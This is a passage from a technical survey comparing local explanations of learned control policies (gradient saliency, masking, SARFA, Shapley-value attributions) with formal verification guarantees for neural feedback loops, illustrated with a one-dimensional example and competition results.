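# Local Explanations and Formal Guarantees for Learned Control Policies

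## What is being explained, and what is being guaranteed?

A learned control policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that takes in a description of a situation and returns an action, such as how hard to brake, how much torque to apply to a joint, or whether to advise a pilot to climb. Training adjusts the network's weights until its actions score well, so nobody writes its rules by hand. This is often done by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, receives rewards, and is adjusted to favor the actions that earned more. The resulting policy can work very well, but an engineer can learn almost nothing about why from reading the weights.

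Two bodies of research address this. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain what a policy does, often one decision at a time. Formal verification tries to prove that the policy cannot do certain things once it is connected to the machine it controls. Their claims differ in logical form, as their definitions show, but the two are easy to confuse because both offer grounds for trusting a network that no one can read.

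### Policy, plant and closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant and describe it by equations for how its state changes. The state is whatever list of numbers those equations need, such as positions and speeds. The policy, or controller, maps the state to an action, or maps an observation to an action if sensors give it only a partial or noisy view. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, write the arrangement for a linear plant in discrete time as

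x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c + ω(t)
y(t) = Cᵀx(t) + ν(t)
u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the state, y the observation, π the policy and u its action. A, B and C are known matrices and c is a known outside input. The term ω is a disturbance acting on the plant and ν is sensor noise. Everett and colleagues assume that each disturbance lies within a known interval, but nothing about how likely any particular disturbance is.

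The policy and the plant together form the closed loop. Each action changes the state that the policy sees next, whereas in photo labelling, for example, a wrong label doesn't change the next photo. Running the closed loop from one starting state produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that follow. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which we consider trajectories.

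Timing is also part of the closed loop, and it can change the result of verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) gives the results of a yearly friendly competition among programs that verify neural network controllers. One task is a pendulum that must be within a given range of angles from half a second to one second after the start. Three programs (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) modeled the controller as picking a torque and holding it for 0.05 seconds, and all three proved that the pendulum complies. A fourth, immrax, modeled the same network and pendulum but had the network react continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches the range too late.

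### What a specification demands

A specification is a precise statement of what trajectories must do. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) builds its specifications from sets of states, such as a starting set, an unsafe set and a goal set.

**Safety** means that no trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set. In one of the competition's tasks, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. For the next 5 seconds, the gap between them must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, or 52 at a speed of 30. The starting set is a range for both cars, so the requirement must hold for infinitely many combinations of starting positions and speeds.

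A car can satisfy many safety specifications by staying parked, so **reach-avoid** specifications also require the system to reach a goal set while staying out of the unsafe set on the way. The competition's navigation task starts a robot at rest in a small square around the point (3, 3) and requires it to be in a square around (0, 0) after 6 seconds. The obstacle fills the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2), blocking the straight line between the two points.

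**Stability** concerns where trajectories settle. Edwards and colleagues call a system stable if, after some time, its state is at an equilibrium, a point where the closed loop no longer moves, and stays there. They allow that time to be infinite, so approaching the equilibrium ever more closely also counts. A stable system can still be unsafe, like a car that swerves through the oncoming lane before settling into its own, so they also define a combined property, stable while avoiding the unsafe set.

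Temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", can express more complex requirements. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once. Using these languages takes a lot of computation, and most work on neural network controllers sticks to simpler requirements.

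### The claim that a local explanation makes

Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they set out to explain, which may be the whole policy, a stretch of interaction with the environment, or one choice of action in one state. An account of the single choice is a local explanation, and an account of the policy as a whole is a global one; *TREX* (2026), on explaining agents that pursue several objectives, draws the same line. The commonest local explanation is a set of importance scores, which for image inputs becomes a saliency map marking how strongly each pixel affects the output. Its logical form is roughly this:

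At state s the policy returned a = π(s), and input i had importance eᵢ, for i = 1, …, n.

A feature attribution describes one state s and one output. It does not refer to the plant, so it would be equally true if the same network were steering a different vehicle. Many methods compute the scores by checking how the output changes at neighbouring inputs, but they do not model the action's effect on the plant. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a state s′ close to s at which the policy would have chosen another action, and so asserts that at least one such state exists.

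Some local explanations look ahead. Among the papers on single actions, Saulières counts 54 that explain a choice by the importance of its inputs and 31 that explain it by its expected outcomes. One method in the second group records during training how often the agent reached its goal from each state, and in how many steps. The explanation for an action can then cite a probability of success. For a person deciding whether to step in, that may be more useful than a heat map. But the probability is still a frequency estimated for one state, and it does not describe what happens when the agent fails.

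### The claim that a guarantee makes

A formal guarantee is a proof that a specification holds for every case in a stated set, under stated assumptions. For safety it reads:

The state x(t) is outside the unsafe set at every time t from 0 to the horizon T, for every starting state x(0) in X₀ and every disturbance sequence w that the assumptions allow.

The guarantee must hold for every starting state in X₀, which is normally a continuous region, so no finite set of test runs can cover it. It must also hold when the disturbance at each step is the worst the assumptions allow. The horizon T may be finite or infinite, and the two cases need different methods of proof. Other specifications place different requirements on the trajectory (a reach-avoid guarantee requires the state to end inside the goal set), but they still cover every starting state and every allowed disturbance.

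An intermediate kind of claim, which also counts as a proof, has the form "if the input lies in the set X, then the network's output lies in the set Y". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) study such claims in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. For a policy, the claim might be that the network never picks "forward" when an obstacle is straight ahead, for any sensor error up to some size. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call this step-wise verification and contrast it with multi-step verification, which covers the plant and whole trajectories. A step-wise claim covers infinitely many inputs and is far stronger than a saliency map, but both concern only the network. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe over a long run.

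Training does not optimise for either claim. Reinforcement learning aims for a high expected return, which is the probability-weighted average of total reward over trajectories. A policy can have a high average and still occasionally fail disastrously. Suppose one policy earns 100 on 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and crashes on the other, for a reward of −1,000. Its expected return is 99.89. A second policy that never crashes and earns 99.5 every time scores lower, so training for return favours the policy that crashes. Changing the crash reward to −100,000 lowers the first policy's average to 89.99 and reverses the ranking, but a larger penalty still does not rule out crashes.

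Testing can also miss this case. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, 1,000 test runs will all finish without a crash about nine times out of ten. Marzari and colleagues observe that many safety-critical failures are improbable events that appear only over a long horizon.

A guarantee that must hold in every case gives a one-in-a-billion combination of disturbances the same weight as ordinary conditions. A policy that fails only under that combination gets no guarantee, however well it performs otherwise. Someone who cares mainly about typical performance may reasonably prefer an average measure. Probabilistic guarantees, which bound the chance of a violation, lie between averages and guarantees that cover every case.

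### Verified, falsified, unknown

A guarantee over infinitely many cases is either true or false, but a verifier, the program that tries to prove it, can return three verdicts. *Verified* means it found a proof. *Falsified* means it found a counterexample, which is an allowed starting state and disturbance sequence whose trajectory violates the specification. *Unknown* means it found neither, because its method was inconclusive or it ran out of time.

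A guarantee claims that every trajectory satisfies a property, so a single violating trajectory is enough to refute it. Searching for such a trajectory is called falsification. Manganaris and colleagues point out that the search need not be exhaustive and requires fewer assumptions about the policy and the plant than verification does, so it can handle systems that are too large to verify. However, failing to find a violation does not prove that the guarantee holds.

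A verifier is sound if it never declares a specification satisfied when it is not. Soundness is what justifies calling a result a guarantee, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Completeness is harder to achieve. Liu and colleagues call a method complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only when the specification is violated.

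Many verifiers deliberately give up completeness because the exact reachable set, meaning all the states that the closed loop can be in at a given time, usually takes too much computation when the loop contains a neural network. These verifiers instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. Suppose a water tank's level must stay below 5 metres and its true maximum is 4.2. If the over-approximation has a maximum of 4.8, the tank is safe, because the true levels cannot be higher than that. If the maximum is 5.3, the result is inconclusive, because the tank may never reach the levels above 5. A loose over-approximation is still sound, but it can leave true specifications unproved, so researchers try to make these sets tight.

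The competition shows that a verification program can return "unknown" even when a specification is true. In one task, a network must hold a double pendulum, which has two jointed links, upright and keep its angles and speeds within set ranges for one second. CORA returned "unknown" after about 6 seconds, but CROWN-Reach verified the specification in 67 seconds by splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it in about 14 minutes using 72 pieces. A second controller had to keep the pendulum within tighter ranges. All three programs found violations, and CROWN-Reach needed only a simulation from one corner of the starting set.

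Even a counterexample needs checking, because simulations of continuous systems are approximate and a run that appears to leave the safe set by a tiny margin may not actually leave it. When a random simulation turns up a violation, CORA therefore recomputes that run with sound set-based methods before it reports "falsified". Sasaki and colleagues report an inconclusive case, a spacecraft docking task on which both CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown" although the simulations looked fine. JuliaReach could prove the specification after the range of starting velocities was halved, so its guarantee covers fewer cases than the original task.

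### A one-dimensional example

All of these notions fit into a closed loop whose state is a single number. Call it the one-dimensional example. The plant is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

so that without any control the state would grow by a fifth at each step. There are no disturbances, and the policy sees x exactly. It pushes back in proportion to the state, up to a limit:

u = −clip(0.4x, −0.4, 0.4)

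The function clip returns its first argument if that argument lies within the two bounds, and otherwise returns the nearer bound. The action is therefore −0.4x when x is between −1 and 1, 0.4 when x is below −1, and −0.4 when x is above 1. This limit is like a motor's maximum torque. The safety specification requires |x| ≤ 5 at all times.

This policy is a neural network, if a very small one. A ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With two of them,

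u = 0.4 − ReLU(0.4x + 0.4) + ReLU(0.4x − 0.4)

The network has one hidden layer of two ReLU neurons and computes u = 0.4 − ReLU(0.4x + 0.4) + ReLU(0.4x − 0.4). Below x = −1, both ReLUs return zero, so u = 0.4. Between −1 and 1, only the first is active, so u = 0.4 − (0.4x + 0.4) = −0.4x. Above 1, both are active and the terms in x cancel, leaving u = −0.4. The same method works in full-sized problems. Everett and colleagues append ReLU layers to a controller network to represent the limits of its actuators, and *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2023) rewrites a saturated control input exactly in terms of ReLUs.

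From x(0) = 0.5, the policy returns u = −0.2 and the plant moves to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. At 0.4 it returns −0.16, and the next state is 0.32. A local explanation would explain why the policy returns −0.2 at x = 0.5. A guarantee would be a claim that |x(t)| ≤ 5 for every t and every x(0) in a specified starting set X₀.

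## How do saliency and sensitivity methods explain a policy?

Saliency and sensitivity methods mostly work by changing part of one state and measuring how much this changes a number that the network computes from the state. The parts of the state that change the number most get the highest scores. The methods differ in which number they track and how they change the state, and different choices can give very different scores for the same decision.

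Much of this work began with video games, where the state is an image. Saulières counts 32 papers that make saliency maps for policies, usually ones that play Atari 2600 games. In 15 of them the map comes from an attention mechanism, a layer built into the network that weights each region of the image. The methods in the other papers explain a network from outside, so they also work on policies that somebody else has already trained.

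A game-playing policy often assigns a probability to each available action. It computes a raw score for each action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Many agents also estimate future reward, using V(s), the expected return from state s, or Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest Q. A saliency or sensitivity method can track logits, probabilities, V or Q.

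### Gradients

The oldest of these methods uses derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers. If a network's score for a label were a linear function of the image, S(I) = wᵀI + b, then the size of each weight in w would show how much the corresponding pixel mattered. Real networks are not linear, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates the score, with weights

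w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

The absolute values of these weights form the saliency map. In a colour image, each pixel gets the largest of these values across its colour channels. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, finds all the weights in one backward pass, so producing the map takes little more computation than running the network.

*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the method to game-playing agents. Its network has one branch for V(s) and another for the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice. Differentiating each branch with respect to the game frames gives two maps, |∇V(s)| and |∇A(s, a*)|, where a* is the action with the highest advantage. In the driving game Enduro, V was sensitive to the score display and the horizon, where new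 cars appear, while the advantage was sensitive to cars on an immediate collision course. Researchers call this method Jacobian saliency, after the matrix of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs.

For the one-dimensional example, the saliency map is a single number, du/dx. Near x = 0.5 the action is −0.4x, so the gradient is −0.4. Near x = 1.5 and x = 2.5 the action is constant at −0.4, so the gradient is 0.

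The input x can matter even when the gradient is 0. At x = 1.5, x is the policy's only input, and the policy pushes back with full force because x is large. The gradient is 0 there because it measures the effect of a tiny change in x, which has no effect once the action has reached its limit. The gradient is also 0 at x = 2.5, although the closed loop behaves very differently when it starts from that state.

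### Blurring and masking

The alternative is to make a larger change to a small part of the state. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, took this route because they found gradient maps of game-playing agents hard to interpret. Moving an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any real game frame. Covering part of the frame with a grey square has its own problem, because the square adds edges and a colour that were not there before. They blur a small region instead:

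I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. M is a mask that is largest at a chosen pixel (i, j) and fades out around it, so I′ is blurry near (i, j) and sharp elsewhere. Their agents are actor-critics, which train a policy (the actor) alongside an estimate of V (the critic), and each part gets its own map:

S_π(i, j) = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²
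S_V(i, j) = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where ℓ is the vector of logits. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain, and the score measures how much that changes the output. Every score requires another run of the network, so Greydanus and colleagues compute scores only at every fifth pixel in each direction and stretch the result to full size. On their 80-by-80 frames, that takes 256 perturbed runs instead of 6,400.

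In one Pong frame, with the ball approaching the agent's paddle, the saliency map highlighted the paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise sequence of moves. But the network has a memory of earlier frames, and the method blurs only the current one. The ball could therefore score low even if the policy depends on its position, because the network may already have enough information about it from earlier frames.

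The one-dimensional example has a single input, x, with no neighbouring values to blur it with. The equivalent is to replace x with a reference value and measure how much the action changes. The obvious reference is 0, where the policy does nothing, but the table also includes results for a reference of 1.2.

| State x | Action u | Gradient | Change in action if 0 replaces x | Change in action if 1.2 replaces x |
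|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The variable x matters most in exactly the states where its gradient is 0 if the reference value is 0, but it doesn't matter in those states if the reference value is 1.2. All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices such as the reference value and the distribution of perturbations. They argue that scores are meaningful only relative to those choices and propose a checklist for reporting them.

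Pixels are also an awkward unit for people, who think in terms of ghosts and paddles. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects. Their program finds an object by template matching, which means sliding a small picture of it across the frame until the two match. It then paints over the object in the background colour to get a new frame s_o, and computes

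w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

The sign of w shows whether an object raises or lowers the expected return of an action, which the squared scores don't show. If removing a ghost raises the expected return of moving right from 10 to 14, the ghost scores −4 for that move. A pellet whose removal lowers the return gets a positive score. With k objects on the screen, the method runs the network 2k times.

Painting over a ghost or blurring a ball can create a frame the game would never produce. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) warn in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that the network's output on such frames may not be meaningful.

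### Scoring effects on the chosen action

An object can change the value of a move without being a reason for that move. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess position in which White's best move is to trap Black's rook and queen with a bishop. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but losing it would make every White move worse, so object saliency gives it a high score. A score like S_π makes a different error with one of Black's pawns. Removing the pawn makes another bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy's output as a whole. The score therefore marks the pawn as important, even though removing it does not affect the value of the chosen move.

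Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), tries to correct both errors. It removes feature f to get s′ and computes Q for every action that is legal in both states. A softmax over these values gives the relative standing of the chosen action â:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)
Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If removing a piece lowers every Q by the same amount, Δp is 0. SARFA then applies a second softmax to all the actions except â, once in s and once in s′, and measures how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they are identical. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a discount K:

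K = 1 / (1 + D)
S[f] = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A large D means that removing the feature mostly changed the values of the other actions relative to one another, so K and the score fall. For example, a program might choose among three moves with Q-values 2, 1 and 0, and pick the first. The numbers below are made up, but the pieces play the same roles as in the chess position, where a knight protects the bishop and makes the tactic work.

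| Piece removed | New Q-values | Drop in Q of the chosen move | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −1, −2, −3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Pawn | 2, 1, 5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Object saliency would rank the queen first, but SARFA gives the queen a score of 0. The discount lowers the pawn's score from 0.76, which is above the knight's, to 0.52, which is below it, so the correction is only partial. When only two actions are available, the discount corrects nothing, because the second softmax always gives the one remaining action probability 1. SARFA also needs a list of separate actions, so it does not apply directly to a policy that outputs a torque.

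### Current work on saliency maps

Recent research on saliency for policies focuses less on single frames. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards one layer at a time. In the simplest version, each neuron divides its share of the output among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. They prefer this method because its maps are sharper than gradient maps and it needs fewer runs of the network than blurring does.

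Beylier and colleagues then add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, average over a fixed set of frames, and repeat the calculation throughout training. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the bricks ended up with about 60% of the relevance in agents trained by two algorithms (DQN and QR-DQN) and about 20% in agents trained by two others (A2C and PPO). As a cross-check, they repeat their main comparisons using gradients, blurring, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

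### Shapley values for action probabilities

Changing one input at a time misses inputs that can replace each other. If two sensors report the same speed and the policy can use either, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shapley values avoid this by removing inputs in every possible combination.

The idea comes from a 1953 paper in game theory by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a payoff fairly among players. Let F be the set of players and v(C) the payoff that a group C can obtain without the others. Player i receives

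φᵢ(v) = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of group C arrive before i if the players arrive in random order. The second is the gain when i joins C. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average gain on arrival. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so whichever party arrives second turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3.

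Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between having all the players and having none.
- Linearity: in a weighted sum of two games, each player gets the same weighted sum of their values in the two games.
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every group get equal values.
- Nullity: a player who never adds anything gets zero.

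To explain an action, Beechey and colleagues treat the features of the state as players and the probability of the action as the payoff. This requires a probability for the action when some of the features are missing, but the network accepts only complete states. Their solution is to average over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features:

π̃ₛᵃ(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C] = Σ_{s′} p^π(s′ | s_C) π(s′, a)

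Here π(s′, a) is the probability that the policy picks a in state s′, and s_C is the list of known feature values. The weight p^π(s′ | s_C) is how often the policy is in state s′ when those features have those values. Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the features in C. When no features are known, it gives the average probability of a over all visited states.

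If the policy outputs a number, such as a torque, its mean action replaces the probability. The one-dimensional example has only one feature, x, so by efficiency x gets the whole difference between the action and the average action. If the average is 0, x scores −0.4 at both x = 1.5 and x = 2.5.

Their running example is a vehicle that reaches a junction where a sign points right and gives the distance to the destination as 10 miles. Agent A follows the arrow if it can see it and otherwise picks a direction at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the arrow or the 10 and picks at random only if it sees neither. The probabilities of turning right are:

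| Visible features | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 1 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 1 |
| Distance only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two features can arrive in two orders. For agent A, direction raises the probability from 0.5 to 1 whether it arrives first or second, so direction scores 0.5 and distance scores 0. For agent B, direction adds 0.5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, because by then distance has already raised the probability to 1. Direction and distance therefore score 0.25 each. Both agents always turn right when they see the whole sign, so the scores differ only because of what the agents would do if they saw part of it.

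For a real network, the attributions depend heavily on how one fills in the missing features. On this route the vehicle sees only two signs, first (right, 10) and then (left, 2). Averaging over matching visited states gives direction and distance 0.25 each, even if the network ignores distance, because 10 miles is enough to identify the first junction. If the missing values are instead drawn independently of the known ones, a network that uses only the arrow gets 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance, as agent A did.

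The advantage of the independent version is that an unused input always scores zero. However, it requires running the network on signs that do not exist on the route, such as (left, 10), and Beechey and colleagues argue that changes in the output on such signs are uninterpretable. SHAP, the Python package that most applied work uses for Shapley values, uses the independent version.

Beechey and colleagues show that averaging these scores over many states does not explain the whole policy. When states are weighted by how often the policy visits them, every feature's average contribution to an action's probability is exactly zero, because each score measures a departure from the average and the departures cancel. For the vehicle, direction contributes +0.25 to turning right at the first junction and −0.25 at the second.

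### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

At the first junction, left and right lead to the destination by equally long routes, so the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. Beechey and colleagues base their framework on this distinction. They separate an agent's **behaviour** (the action it takes in a state) from the **outcomes** of that behaviour, measured by expected return, and from **predictions** of those outcomes, which the agent or an outside observer may make. The same Shapley formula applies to all three, with a different payoff v(C) for each.

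For outcomes, the payoff is the expected return of a modified policy:

ṽ(C) = E_μ[G | S = s]

G is the return. Whenever the policy μ is in state s, it acts on only the features in C, using the probabilities π̃ₛᵃ(C). In every other state, it follows the original policy with full information. Changing the policy only in s isolates the value of having the information there.

In the road example, each action gives a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gives 10. The expected return from the first junction is 8 whichever way the vehicle turns, so direction and distance both score 0. At the second junction, the correct turn returns 9, but a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map and ends the run with a return of −1. Turning at random therefore gives an expected return of ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4, so information about the correct turn adds 5. For agent A, direction scores 5 and distance scores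 0, while for agent B each scores 2.5.

For predictions, nothing about the policy changes. The payoff is the best estimate of the return that someone could make from the known features, if v̂(s) is their estimate with full information:

v̂(C) = E[v̂(S) | S_C = s_C]

An observer who doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached would estimate 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing the first sign lowers the estimate by 0.5, a reduction split between the two features. The table compares the three explanations, with missing features filled in by averaging over matching visited states. This averaging makes the policy act like agent B.

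| Sign | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (right, 10) | direction 0.25, distance 0.25 | 0, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |
| (left, 2) | direction 0.25, distance 0.25 | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

In the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same clue can have a positive score for outcome and a negative score for prediction. In the version that Beechey and colleagues use, the code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. Suppose the code is AB and the agent first guesses AA. The resulting clue is that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. The clue gets a large positive score for outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. It gets a large negative score for prediction because it lowers the expected return, whereas a clue that no letters were correct would have left only one possible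 code.

Confusing predictions with outcomes has led to mistaken explanations. Some researchers applied SHAP to an agent's value function, its estimate of V or Q, to explain the agent's choices. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows what can go wrong in a noughts-and-crosses position where the agent must block its opponent or lose. Against a perfect opponent, optimal play always ends in a draw, so the value function predicts 0 in every position and every square gets a score of 0. The outcome explanation instead gives the highest scores to the opponent's two marks, which force the agent to block.

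### Why an outcome attribution is not a bound

An outcome attribution is closer to a formal guarantee than the other scores are, because the expected return depends on the plant and on where each action leads. But it does not bound what can happen. The scores add up to ṽ(F) − ṽ(∅) by efficiency, which is a difference between two averages over trajectories, and an average can be good even when a few trajectories fail.

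Suppose the road after the correct turn at the second junction is risky. Instead of earning 9 every time, the vehicle earns 10 on 999 runs out of 1,000, and on the other it crashes and earns −990. The expected return is still 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 990 = 9. All the payoffs in the Shapley formula are unchanged, so agent B's direction and distance scores are still 2.5 each. However, the risky road violates the specification "never crash", which the safe road satisfies.

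A feature can also score zero even though it determines the outcome. One of the grids in the 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues has a goal to the north, and the best move is north in every square. The agent's y-coordinate determines whether its return is 8 or 9, but the coordinate's outcome score is 0 because the agent would go north even without knowing its y-coordinate. *BXRL* (2026) makes the general point that a feature deeply embedded in the dynamics can score zero if it does not affect decisions. In a car, the condition of the road surface may determine whether full braking is enough to avoid a collision, but it scores zero if the policy brakes fully on every surface.

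*BXRL* also replaces the expected return with any measure of behaviour the user chooses. That measure could be the probability of a crash, which is closer to what a safety specification covers. But someone would first have to estimate that probability, and the scores would show only how each feature moves the estimate away from a baseline. A high crash probability and a low one can differ from their baselines by the same amount.

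### The cost of Shapley values

Exact Shapley values require a lot of computation because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) gives the complexity of one explanation as O(2^|F| · |S|), where |F| is the number of features and |S| the number of states. The largest example in the framework paper is a 4-by-4 game of Minesweeper with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which gives 65,536 subsets and more than 11 billion terms. Explaining outcomes is even harder, because every pair of a state and a subset defines a different modified policy, and each policy needs its own estimate of expected return.

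The approximation that Beechey and Şimşek propose, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to produce the scores. To explain behaviour, the first network receives a state with some features replaced by an impossible value, and it learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Different states can look the same once features are missing, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is then their average, which is exactly π̃ₛᵃ(C). A second network learns scores φ̂ᵢ that make the following error as small as possible, averaged over visited states, actions and subsets C:

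| π̃ₛᵃ(C) − π̃ₛᵃ(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φ̂ᵢ |²

If training samples subsets with the right frequencies, the optimal scores are the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any remainder equally over the features so that efficiency holds. Once trained, the second network computes all the scores for a state in one run. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which estimates the modified policy's return for any state and subset.

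On a small version of Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states, Beechey and Şimşek could compare the results with exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the networks they tested. An error just under that threshold would mean typical mistakes of almost 0.1, so small scores could still be inaccurate. Networks trained on another network's output did worse than networks trained on exact values because errors accumulated. Replacing the first network with one randomly drawn matching state halved the total training time and removed this source of error.

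The largest version of Mastermind used to test FastSVERL has 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training took about as many updates as it did with 24 features, but nobody can compute the exact values at that size, so the accuracy of the scores is unknown. Continuous states, which most physical plants have, are also difficult because FastSVERL depends on how often the policy visits each state, and even a large record of past states covers very little of a high-dimensional continuous space.

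### Shapley values in current practice

Applied work mostly uses SHAP, often together with gradients. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a learned controller of an industrial compressed air system. It averages each input's SHAP values over many samples to find the inputs that matter consistently, such as pressure. It also plots each input's SHAP values against its raw values, so an engineer can check whether the relationship is physically plausible, and breaks down individual decisions for debugging.

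*ReShap* (2026) runs a trained policy, computes a vector of Shapley values for every state it visits, and fits decision trees and regression models to the recorded pairs of states and actions. These simpler models approximate the policy in the part of the state space that the runs covered, and they have no data from outside it.

Other researchers use the scores during training. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes SHAP values for each dimension of the state and uses them to give important dimensions more weight when the policy measures the distance between states. The values come from the critic, which estimates future reward, so in the terms of Beechey and colleagues they explain a prediction. A dimension can help predict future reward without affecting the policy's actions.

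## Do these explanations hold up when tested?

An explanation of a policy can fail in three ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning that its scores don't reflect what the network computes. It may be faithful but give people a wrong idea of the policy. Or people may understand it correctly and still be unable to predict what the policy will do over a whole run. In the one-dimensional example, the gradient of 0 at x = 2.5 is faithful and easy to understand, but it doesn't show where the closed-loop system goes from there.

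These failures need different tests. Researchers can test faithfulness automatically by altering the network or its input and checking whether the scores respond as they should. Testing understanding requires human participants, and testing prediction requires a question about future behaviour whose answer the experimenters know.

### Randomised networks

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and retrained the network, which memorised the wrong labels but could only guess on new images. They point out that if an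 explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it cannot have explained the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU on the way back, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a neural network. A map can therefore trace the outline of a bird and contain almost no information about the classifier. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. In its maps, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost at once.

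Later work questioned the evidence against guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images confounds the test. In standard datasets, a single object in the middle of the picture determines the label, so maps of a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it. They therefore built tasks for which they knew the right map. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted only that photograph, the espresso, for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this version of the test, but so do plain gradients, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between the methods in use.

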